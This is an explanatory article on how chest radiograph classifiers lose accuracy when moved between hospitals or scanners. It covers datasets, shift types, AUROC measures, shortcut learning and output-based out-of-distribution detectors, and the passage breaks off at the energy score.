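# Detecting Hospital and Scanner Shift in Chest Radiograph Classifiers

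## Chest radiograph classifiers and what changes between hospitals

A chest radiograph is a flat X-ray image of the thorax. It is the most common imaging examination in the world, and over the past decade researchers have trained neural networks on hundreds of thousands of these images to recognise findings such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). These classifiers do well on new images from the hospital that supplied their training data, but often do worse on images from other hospitals. One proposed safeguard is a detector, which computes a warning score for each incoming image and flags the image when the score crosses a threshold. Whether detectors respond to a change of hospital, and whether they do so before accuracy falls, depends a good deal on what differs between the hospitals. Hospitals can differ in several ways at once,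 and some of these differences leave no trace in the image.

### From a radiograph to a positive call

Much of the research uses DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers and roughly seven million weights that was designed for photographs. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) compared it with three other architectures on radiographs from Stanford Hospital, and it performed best. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes a typical version in enough detail to follow one image through it.

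They shrink the radiograph to 320 × 320 grey pixels and copy it into three channels, because the network's starting weights come from colour photographs. The convolutional layers turn the image into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. Averaging over the hundred positions leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers, the feature vector h. For each finding, the last layer takes a weighted sum of that list and adds a constant:

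z = w · h + b

The result z is the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier is multi-label, meaning that each of the fourteen findings has its own weights, logit and sigmoid. Logits of 2, 0 and −2 for effusion, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and pneumonia give probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. These can add up to more than 1, in this case 1.5, because one patient can have several findings at once. The softmax function, which photograph classifiers use to pick one class out of many, would force the outputs to add up to 1. A side effect of the multi-label design is that the NIH scheme has no separate output for a normal chest. Low probabilities for all fourteen findings indicate a normal chest, but an image that is not a chest at all could produce the same pattern.

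The classifier reports a finding such as pneumonia when its predicted probability p exceeds the operating threshold for that finding. A threshold of 0.5 would be a poor choice because Chapagai and colleagues gave positive examples up to eight times the weight of negative ones during training, which pushes the outputs above the true frequencies. They instead chose each threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive calls that are right) and sensitivity (the share of true findings caught), on validation images from the training hospital. Another option is to set the threshold to reach a fixed sensitivity, say 95%, and accept the resulting false alarms. Doing this at a new hospital requires labelled images from that hospital, which hospitals installing a classifier usually lack.

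### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three American collections: NIH ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Two others, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam and PadChest from Spain, serve mainly as test sites. The counts below come from the papers that released the data, except the number of patients in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a comparison of public datasets in *CheXpert Plus* (2024).

| Dataset | Hospital and years | Images (patients) | Views | Where the labels come from |
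|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda, 1992–2015 | 112,120 (30,805) | Frontal only | Text mining of reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 (65,240) | Frontal and lateral | Text mining of reports, with an "uncertain" value |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 (65,379) | About two-thirds frontal, one-third lateral | Two text-mining tools, same categories as CheXpert |
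| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, 2018–2020 | 18,000 (not stated) | Frontal, adults only | Radiologists reading the images |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | 160,868 (about 67,000) | Frontal, lateral and others | Physicians labelled 27% of the reports, a neural network the rest |

The last column matters because the NIH pneumonia labels came from written reports, not from radiologists labeling the images. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) used software to find disease terms in the reports, then applied grammatical rules to discard mentions that the radiologist had negated ("no evidence of") or hedged ("may represent"). An image is therefore labeled negative for pneumonia if its report mentions pneumonia only as a possibility.

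Irvin and colleagues labeled CheXpert using only the closing Impression section of each Stanford report, and they kept hedged mentions as a separate "uncertain" value. For consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air), 12.8% of studies are uncertain and only 6.8% are positive. Anyone training on CheXpert has to decide how to treat the uncertain cases, so two classifiers trained on it may have learned different definitions of the same finding. The choice may also affect performance. For atelectasis, the area under the curve was 0.858 when uncertain cases counted as positive and 0.811 when they counted as negative. For consolidation the order reversed, with 0.899 and 0.932. The validation set had only 200 studies and the intervals overlap, so these differences are suggestive at best.

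Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, applied the CheXpert and NegBio labellers to MIMIC-CXR reports on emergency department patients. They used the Impression section where there was one (83% of reports) and otherwise the findings or the last section.

These labelling programs also tend to be less accurate on reports from other hospitals. Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 88% for pneumonia on reports from their own hospital and 57% on reports from Indiana. The CheXpert labeller scored 0.82 at recognising uncertain pneumonia in Stanford reports and 0.47 in the Boston reports that Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist check. The two teams sampled and graded their reports differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a labeller built around one hospital's phrasing should be expected to make more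 mistakes on another's, so label errors can change between hospitals even if the images do not.

The Vietnamese labels, by contrast, come from radiologists who marked the images directly. For *VinDr-CXR*, Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) had 17 radiologists do this without clinical information. Three readers marked each training image. Three also annotated each test image independently, and two more experienced colleagues settled the final labels. Chapagai and colleagues used that test set as an external site, along with the small CheXpert subsets on which several radiologists had agreed. Label quality in their study therefore improves when the hospital changes, which can by itself make a classifier appear to perform better at the new hospital.

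### What differs between two hospitals

Hospitals differ in the patients they image and in how they label the images. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared the NIH collection with radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from a patient-care network in Indiana. The mean age was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. The share of images labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of that gap reflects real differences in illness, since most Mount Sinai radiographs came from portable machines used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while every Indiana patient was an outpatient. Labeling also contributed, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist had raised it as a possibility. Zech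 and colleagues name both causes but cannot say how much each contributes.

Prevalence also differs between the public datasets, though by less. Pleural effusion is positive in 40% of CheXpert studies, 23% of MIMIC-CXR studies, 12% of NIH images and 4% of VinDr-CXR training images.

Sicker patients are also imaged differently. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the image plate and the beam enters through the back. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam enters from the front and the plate is behind the patient, which is how a portable machine images someone in bed. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so it is further from the plate in an AP view and casts a larger shadow. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) warn in *PadChest* that a model trained on few AP images may mistake this larger shadow for cardiomegaly. Posture also changes how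 an effusion looks. It collects at the bottom of the chest and curves up along the chest wall when the patient is standing, but spreads out and appears as a diffuse greyness with no curve when the patient is lying down.

The mix of views varies widely between datasets. Chapagai and colleagues found that AP images made up 38% of their NIH test set and 84% of the CheXpert images with a recorded view. VinDr-CXR has no AP images, so a classifier trained on its Hanoi images and then used at Stanford, where CheXpert was collected, would mostly receive a projection absent from its training data.

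Hospitals also differ in their X-ray machines. Nguyen and colleagues list eight manufacturers at their two hospitals, and each manufacturer applies its own processing for contrast and sharpness before the image is stored. A scanner shift can also happen within one hospital, when a single department buys new equipment. The clearest case of a scanner difference is at Mount Sinai, where the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta portables and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text about laterality and the use of a portable scanner. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two departments apart, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers learned of the equipment difference only afterwards, by looking at the images.

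Technicians also place a small metal token in the corner of the field to mark left or right, and each hospital has its own style. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify an image's hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The tokens helped, but so did most of the image: on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. This shows that images contain enough information to identify the hospital, but not that a shift detector will pick it up, because the network learned from labelled examples from every hospital and a detector normally has examples only from its own.

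Some of what looks like a difference between hospitals comes from whoever prepared the data for release. Hospitals store radiographs in DICOM, a medical format with more grey levels than an ordinary image file and a header describing the acquisition. Each team converted these files in its own way:

- Wang and colleagues rescaled the greys with the default display settings in the header and resized every image to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.
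- Johnson and colleagues stretched each image to the full grey range, equalised the histogram so that every grey level occurs about equally often, and saved it as a compressed JPEG. They also painted black boxes over dates and patient identifiers but left orientation marks in place.
- Stanford's original release had reduced grey levels, and the widely used small version has only about 390 × 320 pixels, as *SHAMSUL* (2023) notes. The DICOM files followed years later, with *CheXpert Plus*.
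- Nguyen and colleagues released DICOM files but removed all text from the image.
- Bustos and colleagues rescaled the greys where the header allowed it and kept the full resolution.

The classifier's own preprocessing then shrinks the image again, to 320 × 320 or 224 × 224 pixels. These steps complicate research on detectors, because a detector that separates MIMIC-CXR files from NIH files may be responding to differences between two conversion scripts. Histogram equalisation alone changes the contrast of every MIMIC-CXR image in the JPEG release, and no clinician at the Boston hospital read the images in that form. A classifier installed at a hospital would take images straight from the archive, so the differences due to conversion scripts would disappear and others would replace them.

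### Five kinds of shift, and which of them an image can show

Site shift is any difference between the radiographs and labels of the training hospital and those of the hospital where the classifier is used. If x is the image and y is its label, we can describe a shift by which part of the joint distribution of x and y has changed.

*Acquisition shift*, or scanner shift, is the part of the shift that comes from differences in equipment, exposure, view and image processing. The same patient, imaged on the same day with a different setup, would give a different image x. One example is an inverted Fujifilm image from the Mount Sinai emergency department. Acquisition shift is visible in a single radiograph, often to the naked eye.

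*Population shift* is a difference in patients' age, sex, build or general health. PadChest includes children under a protocol for those up to three years old, while Nguyen and colleagues filtered children out of VinDr-CXR. A two-year-old's radiograph from Alicante would look different from the images used to train a classifier in Hanoi. A rise in the average patient's age from 47 to 63 would be harder to see, because no single image could show it.

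In *prevalence shift*, a finding becomes more or less common, but images with the finding look the same as before, and so do images without it. Zech and colleagues created almost pure cases by resampling equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai. They set the pneumonia rates at 5% in both, or at 9.9% in one and 0.1% in the other, without altering any radiograph. This kind of shift can't be detected from a single image, but it is faintly detectable in a large batch because the proportion of images showing the finding changes.

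*Label shift* here means a change in the rule that turns an image or its report into a label, though machine-learning papers often use the term for a change in prevalence. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" about a hazy patch, the radiograph is labeled negative under the NIH rules, positive under the Mount Sinai rules, and uncertain under the CheXpert rules. The image is the same in all three cases, so no detector that works from the image can detect the change, even though measured accuracy can change a great deal.

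*New-disease shift* means that patients arrive with a condition for which the classifier has no output. For example, tuberculosis is a label in VinDr-CXR, with 479 positive images in the training set, but is not among the fourteen NIH findings. An NIH classifier can only assign such a case to one or more of its existing outputs, perhaps infiltration or consolidation. The disease is visible in the image, but it may resemble findings the classifier already covers, in which case the image will not look unusual.

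Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) classify shifts differently in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They use "acquisition shift" for deployment at new clinical sites with different scanners and protocols, "manifestation shift" for unseen variants of a disease, and "corruption shift" for damage such as blur or noise. To create an acquisition shift on chest radiographs, they pooled CheXpert, NIH and MIMIC-CXR and held out CheXpert or NIH as the new site. Patients, prevalence and labelling rules change along with the scanners in that design, so they tested site shift as a whole. Nearly every study that swaps one public dataset for another has this problem, which makes it difficult to support claims that a detector detected the scanner change.

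### Out-of-distribution detection and three AUROCs

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training images, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Out-of-distribution detectors try to tell the two apart from the image alone, usually using the trained network's outputs or feature vector. The detector computes a score for each image, and the user sets a threshold, commonly one that falsely flags a small share of in-distribution images, perhaps 5%.

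How hard it is to detect a shift depends on how much the new images differ from those the classifier was built for. *Far shift* means images unrelated to the classifier's purpose, such as one of a knee. This can happen in practice. When Nguyen and colleagues pulled adult chest radiographs from the two hospital archives, mismatched DICOM tags also brought in images of other body parts, and the team had to train a small network to filter them out. *Near shift* means images that still fit the task, such as a frontal chest radiograph from another hospital. A change of hospital almost always produces near shift.

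Studies in this field use the name AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for three quantities that differ in which two groups they compare. Each is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as one half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

Diagnostic AUROC measures how well a classifier's output ranks images with a finding above images without it. It ignores the operating threshold, so it can stay high even when the classifier misses most cases. On CheXpert images, the DenseNet of Chapagai and colleagues still had an AUROC above 0.82 for edema (fluid in the lungs), but with thresholds set at NIH it detected fewer than 1% of the cases.

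Detection AUROC compares shifted images to in-distribution ones, using the detector's score. Its value under label shift is exactly 0.5, because the two groups of images are the same. Under pure prevalence shift there is a ceiling that a line of arithmetic gives. Suppose a finding's prevalence rises from a to b, and the detector's score happens to rank images with the finding above images without it with probability A. Pairs of images that agree on the finding contribute nothing beyond chance, and the rest gives

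detection AUROC = 0.5 + (b − a)(A − 0.5)

If effusion rises from 12% to 40% of images, roughly the gap between NIH and CheXpert, even a score that recognised effusion perfectly (A = 1) would distinguish the new images from the old with an AUROC of only 0.64. A shift that large would make many calibrated probabilities badly wrong but would be nearly undetectable from a single image.

Error-detection AUROC measures how well a confidence score, such as the distance between the output and the operating threshold, separates correct decisions from wrong ones. It can be measured without a change of hospital, since classifiers also make mistakes on radiographs from the hospital where they were trained. Bungert and colleagues list misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection as separate fields of research, and a detector can succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, a score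 that only recognised the metal token in the corner could have an out-of-distribution detection AUROC near 1 and be useless for finding misread radiographs. The errors that matter most for safety are those with a high confidence score, which Bungert and colleagues call silent failures. These can occur whether or not the radiograph looks unusual.

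## What a change of hospital or scanner does to accuracy

A classifier moved to another hospital can get worse in three ways. It may rank images less well, which lowers its diagnostic AUROC. It may lose calibration, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match the true frequencies. For example, of the images given a 30% chance of effusion, perhaps 10% or 60% have one. Its sensitivity at a fixed operating threshold may also change, so that it misses more findings or produces more false alarms than it did at the training hospital. Papers tend to report the AUROC first, but radiologists see the classifier's positive calls, which depend on the threshold.

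### How ranking can hold while the rest fails

Suppose that a pure prevalence shift takes a finding from a to b. Ranking and sensitivity stay where they were, because images with and without the finding score as before. Calibration fails, because the same image now deserves a different probability. Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is a constant added to every logit:

z′ = z + log [ b(1 − a) / (a(1 − b)) ]

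With the pneumonia rates at NIH (1.2%) and Mount Sinai (34.2%), the constant is about 3.8. If the correct probability of pneumonia for an image is 2% at NIH, it would be 47% for the same image at Mount Sinai.

If instead the prevalence stays the same but the new scanner's processing lowers every logit for a finding by the same amount, the images keep their order and the AUROC doesn't change. Sensitivity at the old threshold falls, possibly to zero, and the predicted probabilities are too low. The ranking gets worse only when the change shifts some images' logits more than others.

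These two cases need different corrections, and a hospital may not be able to tell from the outputs alone which one it has. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a change in image characteristics can move the distribution of outputs much as a change in prevalence does, but correction methods that work for acquisition shift fail for prevalence shift.

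### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The founding study is the one by Zech and colleagues, who knew of no earlier test of whether convolutional networks for radiology generalise to outside data. They used 158,323 frontal radiographs from NIH, Mount Sinai and Indiana, and trained one DenseNet-121 on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. All test images came from outside the training sets. The diagnostic AUROCs for pneumonia were:

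| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai test images combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

Both single-hospital classifiers lost accuracy at the other's hospital, by more than chance would explain. The evidence from Indiana is weaker because only 39 of its 3,807 images were positive for pneumonia. The NIH classifier scored 0.725 there, with a 95% interval of 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either no loss or a large one.

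The size of a loss depends on which score is used for comparison. The Mount Sinai classifier dropped from 0.802 at home to 0.717 at NIH, but a classifier trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, so most of the drop seems to come from NIH images or labels being harder. At Mount Sinai, the NIH classifier scored only 0.055 below its home score but 0.107 below the local classifier. A hospital deciding whether to install a classifier would care about the comparison with the local alternative, while a hospital monitoring an installed one usually has only the training hospital's score for comparison.

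Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on every test set to reach 95% sensitivity, so their study does not test whether a threshold transfers. It does show how specificity differs between hospitals at the same sensitivity. The Mount Sinai classifier correctly called 43% of pneumonia-free images negative at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because there were 39 positive images, so the threshold depends on the two or three that score lowest.

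Calibration was much worse than ranking. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted and observed frequencies rise at the same rate. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai classifier made predictions for NIH images, and 10.4 when the NIH classifier made predictions for Mount Sinai images. One would expect errors in these directions from the prevalence correction, since a classifier from a hospital where pneumonia is common overstates the risk at one where it is rarer.

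### Hospital identity as a shortcut

The classifier trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The combined score can be higher than both because it also depends on comparisons between images from different hospitals. The published test results imply that about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the images without it came from NIH. If we draw one image of each kind at random, about three times in four we get a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative, a pair that can be ordered correctly from the hospital alone.

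Zech and colleagues tested this with a trivial rule that ignored the radiograph and ranked every image by the average pneumonia rate at its hospital. The rule scored 0.861, better than either single-hospital classifier scored on images from its own hospital. The trained network probably did something similar. Given its scores within each hospital, it could have reached 0.931 overall only by ranking the Mount Sinai image higher in almost every pair of a Mount Sinai positive and an NIH negative.

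A network can learn to do this without being instructed, because training penalises wrong probabilities and pneumonia is more likely in a Mount Sinai image. The 99.9% identification rates showed that a network can tell the hospital from the image, so it can reduce its penalty by adding about 3.8 to the pneumonia logit of every Mount Sinai image, whatever the lungs look like. This is the same constant as in the prevalence correction. It gives the right probabilities for those two hospitals, but at a third hospital the amount added depends on which training hospital the image resembles, which has nothing to do with disease.

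To check that prevalence was the cause, Zech and colleagues trained networks on the resampled cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / at NIH | AUROC on both hospitals' test images | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
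| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The score at the training hospitals rises with the imbalance in both directions, so the gain can't be due to pneumonia being easier to see in Mount Sinai images. The gain never carried over to Indiana. The shortcut may even have harmed the Indiana results, but this is less certain. All four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one on Indiana images, but the intervals are about 0.18 wide and overlap. Adding the same bonus to every Indiana image's score would not have changed their ranking, so any harm must come from a bonus that varied among the images, or from a network that learned less about lungs because the hospital was already so predictive of pneumonia.

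The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is the most striking in the study, but it is mainly due to a home score that was too high. The 0.931 was measured on patients from both hospitals together, so it doesn't describe accuracy at any single hospital. The classifier trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUROC of the three classifiers in Indiana, although the intervals overlap there too.

The same shortcut can exist within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable radiographs from the inpatient wards were positive for pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department, and the two used different scanners. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images could therefore use the scanner as weak evidence of pneumonia. If the hospital later swapped the scanners, such a network would tend to overestimate the probability of pneumonia in emergency patients and underestimate it in inpatients.

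Newer networks also encode where an image came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) examined large networks pretrained on many images for later reuse. A linear classifier fitted to their feature vectors identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857, and the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466. Site information that a fitted classifier can recover may still not trigger a detector, for reasons explained later.

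Some shortcuts do not depend on the hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a tube, so many NIH images with a pneumothorax also show a tube. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet, a classifier trained on NIH images, on 6,258 radiographs of patients lying down at the university hospital in Munich. When the images with a pneumothorax showed tubes and the others did not, its AUROC reached 0.875. When only the images without a pneumothorax showed tubes, its AUROC was at most 0.593, and for the largest pneumothoraces, which should be the easiest to detect, it was 0.550, about the same as guessing.

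The classifier had this failure before it was tested in Munich, and testing on more NIH images would tend to hide it because they share the same link between tubes and disease. On other findings, CheXNet did better in Munich than in its original publication, scoring 0.851 against 0.780 for suspicious nodules. For effusion, it scored 0.897 on upright emergency patients and 0.762 on critically ill patients lying down, compared with the published 0.864. The reference labels came from radiologists for the first group and from CT scans for the second, so posture may not explain the whole gap.

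### Thresholds that stop working

Chapagai and colleagues tested two classifiers on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR without changing their NIH thresholds. One was a DenseNet-121 and the other a vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches. Averaged over the eight findings that NIH and CheXpert share, AUROC fell modestly between NIH and CheXpert, from 0.857 to 0.824 for the DenseNet and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the transformer.

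For some findings, sensitivity did not change in line with AUROC. The DenseNet still ranked edema cases well at CheXpert, but its sensitivity fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one case out of 121. The transformer found none of the edema cases, despite an AUROC of 0.76. The DenseNet's sensitivity for cardiomegaly also fell, from 40.9% to 13.6%. However, the transformer's sensitivity rose from 49.5% to 70.0% for atelectasis at CheXpert and from 20.2% to 44.7% for fibrosis at VinDr-CXR.

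If the logits of images with edema follow a bell curve, a sensitivity of 42.4% puts the threshold 0.2 standard deviations above their average, and a sensitivity of 0.8% puts it 2.4 above. By this rough calculation, their average dropped by about 2.2 standard deviations relative to the threshold. The logits of images without edema presumably dropped by a similar amount, since otherwise the AUROC would have fallen sharply.

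Chapagai and colleagues do not establish why this happened. A change in contrast from the scanners or the file conversion is a plausible cause, because edema often appears as a diffuse haze. The patients also differed in age, with a median of 62 in the CheXpert data (among those with a recorded age) and 48 in the NIH data.

A hospital that reviewed only the classifier's positive calls would probably not have noticed the problem, because the missed edema cases would not have been among them. The share of the DenseNet's positive calls that were right also rose after the move, from 36% at NIH to 53% at CheXpert, where several findings are far more common and the labels are cleaner.

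Thresholds can also produce too many positive calls. *NeuroPlast* (2026) describes a pneumonia classifier trained on children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. The classifier ranked the new images well, with an AUROC of 0.949, and found 99.4% of the pneumonia cases. But it called pneumonia in about 41% of the normal images, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. Choosing a new threshold on local images would likely recover much of the lost accuracy, as it would for edema at Stanford.

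The accuracy of commercial products can also vary between hospitals. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran hChestXR on radiographs of 940 adults at three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian one, using the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50 at every site. CT scans confirmed the findings, and radiologists judged which were visible on the radiograph. Across hospitals, sensitivity for effusion ranged from 69% to 91% and specificity from 81% to 95%. Sensitivity for nodules and masses ranged from 58% to 83%.

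These ranges need some caution because one hospital had only 13 effusions, so a single image there changes sensitivity by almost 8 percentage points. Basar and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. They also had no access to the underlying probabilities, so nobody can tell from their data whether the ranking or the threshold was at fault.

The share of positive effusion calls that were correct varied even more, from 14% to 89%. Differences in how common effusion was could explain most of that variation, even if the software worked equally well everywhere. Effusion was present in 4.3% of images at one hospital and 32.9% at another. If the software had its overall sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 87% at both, about 22% of positive calls would be correct at the first hospital and 76% at the second.

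### How cleaner labels raise a score

Averaged over the ten findings that Chapagai and colleagues could evaluate on VinDr-CXR, the Hanoi dataset, the DenseNet's AUROC rose from 0.829 on the NIH data to 0.893, and the transformer's rose from 0.817 to 0.886. The most likely explanation, which Chapagai and colleagues also favour, is that the Hanoi test labels are better.

Wrong labels in a test set drag the AUROC towards 0.5. Say that a fraction α of the images labelled positive don't have the finding, that a fraction β of those labelled negative do, and that these mistakes fall at random. If A is the AUROC against the truth, the measured value is

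measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(A − 0.5)

If 15% of positive labels and 1% of negative labels were wrong, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.893, the Hanoi figure, would measure 0.830, almost exactly the NIH result. This doesn't show that the NIH labels have those error rates, but modest error rates are enough to produce the whole gain. The Hanoi images, all PA views, may also be easier to read than the NIH mixture of views.

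The same reasoning makes the CheXpert result look worse. Radiologists labelled those test images too, so cleaner labels should have raised the score, but it fell. Under the error rates in the example, the DenseNet's 0.857 at NIH would correspond to a true AUROC of about 0.925, and the real loss would be nearer 0.10 than 0.03. This is speculative, since the errors in text-mined labels are unlikely to be random, but the real loss can clearly be larger than the measured one. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that external scores may be better or worse than internal ones for reasons like this.

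### Changing the scanner but not the hospital

PadChest allows a narrower comparison than switching datasets does. Its images come from one hospital with two scanners, and *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) notes that the scanner is recorded for every image.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained pneumonia classifiers on adult PA images from one scanner, Philips or IDC, and tested them on images from the other. They used three architectures with three random starts each. For each test, they chose images from the test scanner to match the joint distribution of pneumonia status and age group in the training scanner's images. This left 6,179 Philips images, 121 of them with pneumonia, and 2,542 IDC images, 153 of them with pneumonia. They measured average precision,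 which summarises the share of positive calls that are correct as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

Classifiers trained on IDC images did substantially worse on Philips images, while those trained on Philips images did better on IDC images. The scanner therefore matters, but switching to an unfamiliar one doesn't always reduce performance. Perhaps pneumonia is easier to see in the IDC images, or the patients sent to that machine had more obvious disease. Matching on age and pneumonia status does not rule out the second explanation. Printed text could also act as a shortcut. *Counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) points out that some of the images from the non-Philips scanner have text printed on them, while the Philips images have none.

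The second half of the study addresses the patient problem indirectly. Stammel and colleagues trained a generative model on images from both scanners, with the scanner type and the patient's recorded sex as inputs. To convert an image, the model infers hidden variables that describe it, then rebuilds the image from those variables with the scanner input switched to the other make. The result should show how the same patient would have looked on the other scanner.

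For every combination of model and shift, the classifiers' scores moved in the same direction on these converted images as on the real ones. For the move to Philips, the change in average precision predicted from the converted images was off by 0.017 on average. Predictions from ordinary edits to brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur were off by 0.041 to 0.045 and underestimated the drop. The converted images show the original patients, so this suggests that the appearance of Philips images causes much of the loss.

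The generative model learned how Philips images look from the patients whom the hospital imaged on that scanner, so it may also have learned some differences between the two scanners' patients. The correlation of 0.93 between predicted and real changes is weaker evidence than it appears, because it pools a shift that lowered scores with one that raised them, and predicting those two directions correctly is enough to produce a high correlation. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.49. When Stammel and colleagues trained on one recorded sex and tested on the other, scores changed less, and less consistently, than they did between scanners.

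Comparable work on chest radiographs is scarce, but several recent studies compare manufacturers in mammography, which also uses X-rays. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems on images from GE machines and applied them to Philips images from similar patients. The false-positive rate rose by 442%, 63% and 436%, and cancer detection rose by 33%, 11% and 33%. Setting the thresholds on Philips images and applying them to GE images reduced both. This is the same kind of threshold failure as the Stanford one, and the most likely cause here is the change of equipment.

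A new threshold does not always help. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports that one algorithm came close to the standard double reading by radiologists on Siemens and GE machines but did considerably worse on Philips machines, even with a separate threshold for each device. By contrast, the three systems in the 2025 study did better on Philips images than on GE images. The effect of a machine on accuracy therefore depends on which AI system is used. Training data probably explains part of this. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025) found that breast density models trained on one manufacturer's images did significantly better on that manufacturer's images than on those from other manufacturers.

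Accuracy often falls after a move to a new hospital or scanner, but the size of the loss varies a great deal and sometimes there is none, so a detector needs to do more than notice the change. In PadChest, the difference between Philips and IDC images is the same whichever scanner supplied the training images, but accuracy fell when the classifier moved in one direction between them and rose in the other. On the same set of CheXpert radiographs, the transformer missed every case of edema but found a larger share of the atelectasis than it had at NIH. A detector that gives each radiograph a single warning score cannot represent both results.

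## How softmax, ensemble and feature-distance detectors score a radiograph

Detectors built on a trained classifier compute a warning score in one of three ways. Output scores use the logits or probabilities that the classifier already computes. Ensemble scores combine the outputs of several networks. Feature scores measure how far the image's feature vector lies from those of the training images. Researchers developed most of these methods on small photographs that each belong to exactly one class, so the output scores must be adapted for radiographs, which can have several findings or none.

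### Scores from the classifier's outputs

With K classes, the softmax probability of class k is

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the simplest detector in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. It flags an image if the classifier's largest softmax probability is below a threshold, which needs no extra training and almost no extra computation. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and calls its score a baseline that is still not trivial to beat.

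The largest softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead for one logit becomes a near-certain prediction. But detection depends only on how the scores rank, and real digits usually scored even higher than the noise, which gave a detection AUROC of 0.90.

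Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest, and the detector flags high values:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but the first set has an entropy of 0.67 and the second 0.95. In practice, the choice between maximum and entropy seems to make little difference. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which they describe as similar to entropy, and its results correlated highly with those of the maximum.

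Both scores inherit a limitation of softmax, which keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, −2 and −3, with a maximum of 0.997 in each case. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level as well:

E = −T log(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

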